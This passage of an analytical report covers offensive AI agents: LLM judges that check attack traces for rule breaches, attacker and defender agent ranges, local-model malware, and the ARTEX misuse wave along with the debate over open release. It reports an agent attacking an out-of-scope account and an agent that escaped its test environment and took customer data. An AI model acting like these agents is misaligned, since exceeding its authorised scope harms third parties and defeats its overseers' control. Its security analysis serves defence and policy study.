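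The researchers treated human experts' answers to the same questions as correct and measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false passes and false failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.83, while random answers scored 0.49. GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi K2 both scored 0.79, within the margin of error of the top score.

Scores varied widely within these averages. Claude scored 0.86 on objectives but only 0.50 on operational security, where GPT-4.1 reached 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost about 16 cents per run and scored 0.72 overall, but only 0.06 on operational security. GPT-4.1's strong result calls for caution because it was judging an agent that ran on GPT-4.1, and a model may rate its own work too generously, although nothing in the results shows that it did.

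The judges' mistakes also matter for anyone who wants to use them as a safeguard. In some runs, the agent attacked an account that was out of scope. Several open models passed the agent after checking a handful of its tool calls and finding no sign of that account, leaving more than 100 calls unread. Other judges were too strict, and some counted cracking a stolen password hash as brute-forcing a login, which the rules prohibited. Wording the rubric more precisely fixed the overly strict judgements, so organisations will have to test their rubrics as well as their judges.

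Caldwell and colleagues graded only three runs, all by one agent on one network. Each judge graded every run five times, which shows how consistent the judges are but doesn't test them on any new behaviour. The method looks promising for sorting through long traces, but an organisation that needs to know whether an agent broke the rules should still have a person check.

### Attackers and defenders in one network

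Dreadnode later released two open-source tools for testing defenders, according to ThreatCluster's *New Open Source Tools Enhance AI Defense Against Cyber Threats*. DreadGOAD builds a heavily modified version of the GOAD practice network, and Ares runs attacking and defending agents on it. Dreadnode's Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen presented this work in a talk listed as "Catch Me If You Can" in the conference notes *black hat usa 2026*.

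They argued that models are better at attack than defence because attack is easier to grade. A tester can hide a flag and see whether the agent brings it back. A defender has to find the right evidence, put events in the right order and recommend a sensible repair, and judging this usually takes an expert. Developers therefore have far more automatic feedback for improving attackers than for improving defenders. A checklist written in advance doesn't help much, because an attacking agent may take a different route each time.

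Their solution is to score the defenders against what the attackers did. One agent directs seven specialists that attack the network, while another directs four defenders that read its logs. Ordinary code, not a model, extracts what the attackers achieved from their tools' output, and Ares ignores any success that an attacker merely claims. It then scores the defenders on how well they reconstructed those events. Ares can also replay a recorded attack's logs at their original speed, so developers can change the defender and test it against the same attack. Without replay, a better score might only mean that the next attack was easier to spot.

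The defenders used their scores to rewrite their own instructions and tools. Over six rounds, their overall score rose from 55% to 75% on the attacks they practised on, and from 54% to 72% on attacks held back for testing. The held-back results are more reliable, since defenders could improve on familiar attacks by learning their details. Much of the gain came from ordering events correctly, after the defenders began to predict the attacker's next move instead of only reacting.

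In a demonstration, the defenders detected 91% of the attackers' actions but did poorly at detecting the theft of login details, one of the most important parts. The attackers obtained four sets. The defenders missed one theft completely and mistook two others for routine activity. They spotted the request behind the fourth, but the attackers cracked that password offline, where the network's logs couldn't record it.

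Scoring a defender against an answer key made from attacks doesn't show how it would perform on a real company's network, where most unusual events are harmless and a defender that raises constant false alarms is of little use. Dreadnode estimated that the test network can produce about 240,000 different attacks, but it calculated that figure by multiplying possible variations, not by running the attacks.

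### Malware that uses the victim's own model

Dreadnode has also built prototype malware that uses a language model on the victim's machine. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, credits the company but names no individual, so there is no basis for attributing the work to Landers. Clark also doesn't list Rigging or the SDK among the malware's components.

Malware often receives commands from an outside server, and defenders can look for that traffic. A program that used a local model to choose its actions wouldn't need that connection. To test this, the researcher asked a small model, Phi-3-mini, to find a misconfigured service on a Windows computer, use it to gain higher privileges and create a harmless file as proof. It succeeded, and the researcher called the approach "fairly straightforward to implement".

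The model still needed a lot of help. The researcher wrote special tools for it and used a much stronger AI system to improve its instructions over several rounds. The test also began with the malware already on the machine, so it didn't show that the malware could break in, spread or escape detection. And one success doesn't show how often the malware would work.

Few computers at the time had both a suitable model and the hardware to run it. The researcher seems to have used a gaming desktop rather than one of the newer PCs that come with a model installed, so the test may not have shown the malware using a model already on the computer. A later issue of Import AI describes an academic prototype that runs its model on the processors of the computers it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect others.

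## Should tools for building offensive AI agents be released openly?

A red team and a criminal can run the same attack agent, so a developer who publishes one helps both. Landers and Pearce defended building such agents in a joint interview with their investor, Decibel, around the time of Dreadnode's 2025 funding round. A hard test of their arguments came in autumn 2026, when attackers used free, open-source attack agents against companies and governments in many countries. Security agencies call these tools agentic offensive frameworks, meaning software in which AI agents plan and carry out intrusions.

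### ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

The best known is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The user connects a language model and gives ARTEX a target and an objective. One agent breaks the objective into tasks, other agents carry them out with security tools, and ARTEX collects the results in a shared record, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026).

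Autumn-27 meant ARTEX for authorised tests, but attackers were using it within weeks. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) gathers findings from several security companies. Microsoft traced back to August attacks in which agents searched GitHub for leaked passwords and keys and used them to break into cloud accounts. One agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. CrowdStrike found that a group linked to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator directing the attacks at key points.

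On 7 October, ten weeks after the release, CrowdStrike reported a break-in at a South Korean finance company. Autumn-27 then denied any involvement and closed the source code. By then, GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks, copies that their owners can change. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke in late November to several people who were still distributing it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported more than 1,400 running copies exposed to the internet, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers.

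ThreatBook, a Chinese security firm, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and discontinued the open-source version about two months later because attackers were abusing it. The security company Kaspersky had found attackers using it against schools and other education bodies in Africa and Latin America. The project had over 1,300 forks before its removal, and independent copies are still online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

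On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The alert doesn't give the scale of the problem, and a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

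CISA also found that the frameworks use the same techniques, against the same weaknesses, as earlier attackers did. The frameworks add speed and scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had described a new pattern of "machine-speed" intrusions a month earlier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave its own warning on 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency's view that the agents' tools provide "no new capability", but that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because an attacker who can try familiar methods on 200 organisations instead of five will find more that are vulnerable.

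### Warnings and recalls

The README in CyberStrikeAI's repository told people to use the software only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, but attackers used it anyway. Such a warning informs honest users and may help the author in a legal dispute, but the software does not enforce it. The warning may have deterred some people, but nobody can measure that.

Withdrawing the code had more effect, but mostly on honest testers, who lost the one version whose origin they could check. It removed the official download and ended the author's updates, so old copies may slowly stop working as models and tools change. However, other developers have published ARTEX in other languages, according to Microsoft, as cited in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026). Rebranded versions are also circulating, and ThreatBook itself now tells users to question the safety of any fork.

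Anyone about to publish a complete attack agent should assume that the decision is permanent, because a recall fails if even one copy survives. ARTEX was forked by 12,000 people, though a fork takes one click and many of them were presumably researchers or merely curious.

### The founders' four arguments

Dreadnode's founders told Decibel that they started the company because they believed that if they did not push the limits of AI attacks, "someone else will—and probably not with good intentions". This argument holds only if attackers would get equally good tools at about the same time anyway. There is some evidence that they would. CyberInsider reports Google's finding that criminals and state-backed groups are building their own agent systems, and that one criminal used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours.

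Attackers adopted ARTEX quickly, which counts against releasing it openly. Even a group that hit 200 organisations used the free agents, though it could probably have written its own. Cisco Talos judges that the open release and the surviving forks "almost certainly facilitated adoption". The harm to organisations attacked in 2026 matters even if somebody would have built the same thing by 2027.

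The founders also argued that technology is often dual-use. Their example was the Win32 API, the standard interface between programs and Windows, which both hospital software and ransomware use. ARTEX is dual-use too. WorkOS, a platform for software developers, began testing its own systems with ARTEX after someone else's ARTEX agent broke into one of them. But dual use supports open release only if the good uses outweigh the bad ones, and that varies from tool to tool. Hospitals and millions of other users depend on Windows programs every day, while nobody has published a count of the defenders ARTEX has helped.

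Their third claim was that agents would soon run whole attacks at machine speed and that defenders would need similar automation. The forecast was good. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Their premise that automation helps both sides in the same way is weaker. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI as attackers do. An attacking agent can fail hundreds of times with little consequence, while a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers may do more harm than the intruder. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline "can still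 take an hour".

Offensive agents help before an attack by finding weaknesses that the owner can repair. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan to pair "red" agents that look for weaknesses with "blue" agents that respond to threats. So the founders are right that defenders need offensive agents, but defenders also need automation that these agents don't supply. Martin reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

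Finally, Landers and Pearce argued that the sooner defenders understand an exploit, the sooner they can detect it. This favours release only if defenders study the tool before attackers use it and their findings stay valid. ARTEX leaves recognisable traces, and Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* lists more than 270 commands in an hour, odd "zz" strings and the agents' internal labels. But Huntress, a security company, found these in actual intrusions, after the victims had already been attacked. Defenders could perhaps have found some of the traces in July by running the published code, which is an advantage of open source. Attackers can also remove those traces by editing the code, and the NCSC warns that developers of future frameworks may put more effort into stealth.

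All four arguments support building offensive agents more strongly than they support publishing them. The founders spoke of putting their products "in the hands of companies and governments", which does not require offering a finished attack agent to everyone.

### Teaching agents to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) makes a fuller argument for offensive research, starting from the economics of crime. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced crude automated attacks. Agents make tailored attempts cheap. If an attempt costs *c* and a success earns *v*, the attacker makes money whenever the success rate is above *c*/*v*. With invented figures of $2 per attempt and $1,000 per success, the attacker breaks even at one success in 500, so an agent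 can be profitable even if most of its attempts fail.

Zhuo and colleagues then consider the usual safeguards: removing dangerous material from training data, training models to refuse, filtering their output and restricting access. None of these stops an attacker who takes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, retrains it to comply and runs it on private hardware. Refusing to build offensive agents would therefore leave defenders ignorant without disarming attackers. The attacks of the following autumn fit this account well, but they don't show that defenders with offensive agents would have suffered less.

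The paper's proposals point away from open release, although its title sounds like a call for it. It proposes benchmarks that cover a whole attack, agents trained to discover vulnerabilities, and rules that confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, which are closed practice networks. Defence-only agents would then learn from the results.

Confining an offensive agent to a range is the hard part. Zhuo and colleagues argue that restrictions on models fail because models leak and other people reproduce them, and the same could happen to an agent in a range. The range itself can also fail. The ARTEX agent broke into WorkOS even though nobody intended an attack. It belonged to a researcher who was running benchmark tests, and WorkOS says it "escaped its isolated testing environment". The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had taken.

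### How much does one release add?

The harm that matters when deciding whether to release a tool is its marginal risk, meaning the extra damage attackers do because they have it. Four days before ARTEX appeared, Willison (2026) quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek's belief that an open-weight model from 2025, with a harness built for penetration testing, could "scan/hack in most networks". If he is right, attackers already had the model they needed, and withholding one more tool would make little difference.

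Ptacek's remark can also support the opposite argument, however, because it assumes that somebody builds the harness, and ARTEX gives one away. If suitable models are common, the harness may be the scarce part, and publishing a good one adds a lot. The disagreement is over how hard it is to build a good harness. Ptacek's remark is also an untested opinion about what would happen.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike argues that packaging matters. Would-be hackers used to have the intent without the skill, but "now you only need the intent to be successful", he told ABC News. CrowdStrike sells protection against such people, and his claim is too strong if it means that every attempt works, but it is plausible that attackers now need less skill. His view is partly compatible with Ptacek's because they concern different attackers. Ptacek's argument works fairly well for experts but badly for novices.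 A free harness might save an expert group the three weeks it would need to write its own, while a novice who could never have written one gains a new ability.

The timing of the attacks doesn't show how much ARTEX contributed to them. The NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, soon after ARTEX's release, but a similar framework called PentAGI was already public in April, and models were also improving. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that open-weight models were approaching the best closed ones. He said that when combined with ARTEX or another framework, Cairn, they were "really hitting organizations hard".

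TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* offers a useful way to separate the contributions to an agent's performance: the model supplies the reasoning, the framework supplies tools and tracks progress, and the deployment supplies access to the target. Changing any of them can change the result. Researchers could measure the framework's contribution by giving novices and experts the same model and practice network, with ARTEX for half of each group and only basic tools for the rest. The results would be better evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the framework than another count of forks.

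### What Dreadnode has released

"Offensive AI tool" covers things with very different risks. A useful test is how much an attacker would still have to add.

| Release | What an attacker would still need | Dreadnode's nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| General library | A model, attack tools, instructions and a way to run them | Rigging |
| Ready-made attack agent | A model and a target, and sometimes a separate runtime | The `web-security` capability |
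| Test range | The entire attack, since the range provides only practice targets | DreadGOAD |
| Trained offensive model | A harness, tools and a target | None of the tools named here |

Releasing Rigging openly is easy to defend because it adds almost no risk. An attacker without it could use Pydantic AI or write a simple parser. A test range also gives attackers little more than a place to practise, and defenders need one to measure whether their methods work. A trained offensive model would be harder to judge, because its value to an attacker depends on how much more capable it is than the open-weight models already available.

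The `web-security` capability, which has a penetration-testing agent and public source code, is much closer to ARTEX. It needs a Dreadnode runtime, which is an obstacle, but another agent could read its written guides as ordinary text. Ares, the company's system for testing defenders, also contains attack agents, although Dreadnode demonstrated them on a practice network. A defence of Rigging's open licence therefore doesn't apply to everything the company publishes.

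Official warnings from late November 2026 don't name any Dreadnode tool. CISA lists ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. According to Martin, the NCSC names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The Hacker News reports that Italian and Swiss warnings covered several of the same frameworks, as well as DeepSeek Harness.

This is mildly reassuring about Dreadnode's ready-made agents but is almost no evidence about Rigging. Investigators can recognise a framework by the traces it leaves, but a general library like Rigging might leave none when it is used inside a private attack tool. The lists are also short, CISA presents its own as examples, and other incident reports may mention tools that these warnings omit.

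### Middle courses

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. SpecterOps, a security company, maintains a public repository that held 79 skills and 22 agent definitions in August 2026. In *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft*, Hopper (2026), the company's vice-president of engineering, promises that someone who knows the field will review each contribution for usefulness and risk, and that every active tool will have an accountable maintainer. A skill should state when it needs human approval, and sensitive vulnerability details go through private channels. These measures should keep out careless and malicious contributions, much as Dreadnode's automatic scans do for its repository. But Hopper gives no rule for deciding when a skill is too dangerous to publish, and a review can't control what people do after downloading a skill.

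Vetted access gives the developer that control. The tool stays on the developer's servers, and the developer checks who the customers are and can end a customer's use by closing the account. This seems the best available compromise for a finished attack agent, though students and independent researchers may fail checks designed for companies. Attackers could also steal customers' accounts. According to Sabin, Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models and then using the stolen capacity to run further attacks. Dreadnode already hosts its platform, so it could start requiring proof that a customer owns the target.

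Delaying a release works well for a single software flaw, because the vendor can fix it before the details come out. ARTEX targets forgotten keys, old systems and exposed services at thousands of organisations, and no vendor can fix those in 90 days. A shorter private preview could still be worthwhile if detection companies used it to identify the traces the framework leaves before attackers had the code. The delay alone achieves little, and the models users can connect will have improved by the time it ends.

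Requiring a human to approve each risky action mainly protects honest users from accidents. A tester who had to approve every connection to a new address might have noticed an agent trying to connect to WorkOS, although it is easy to approve requests without checking them when there are hundreds. Approval protects much less against deliberate misuse, because the person approving may be an attacker, and an attacker can delete the approval step from open code. CyberStrikeAI advertised "human oversight" among its features, and the group that attacked 200 organisations with ARTEX had a person on its side making decisions throughout the campaign.
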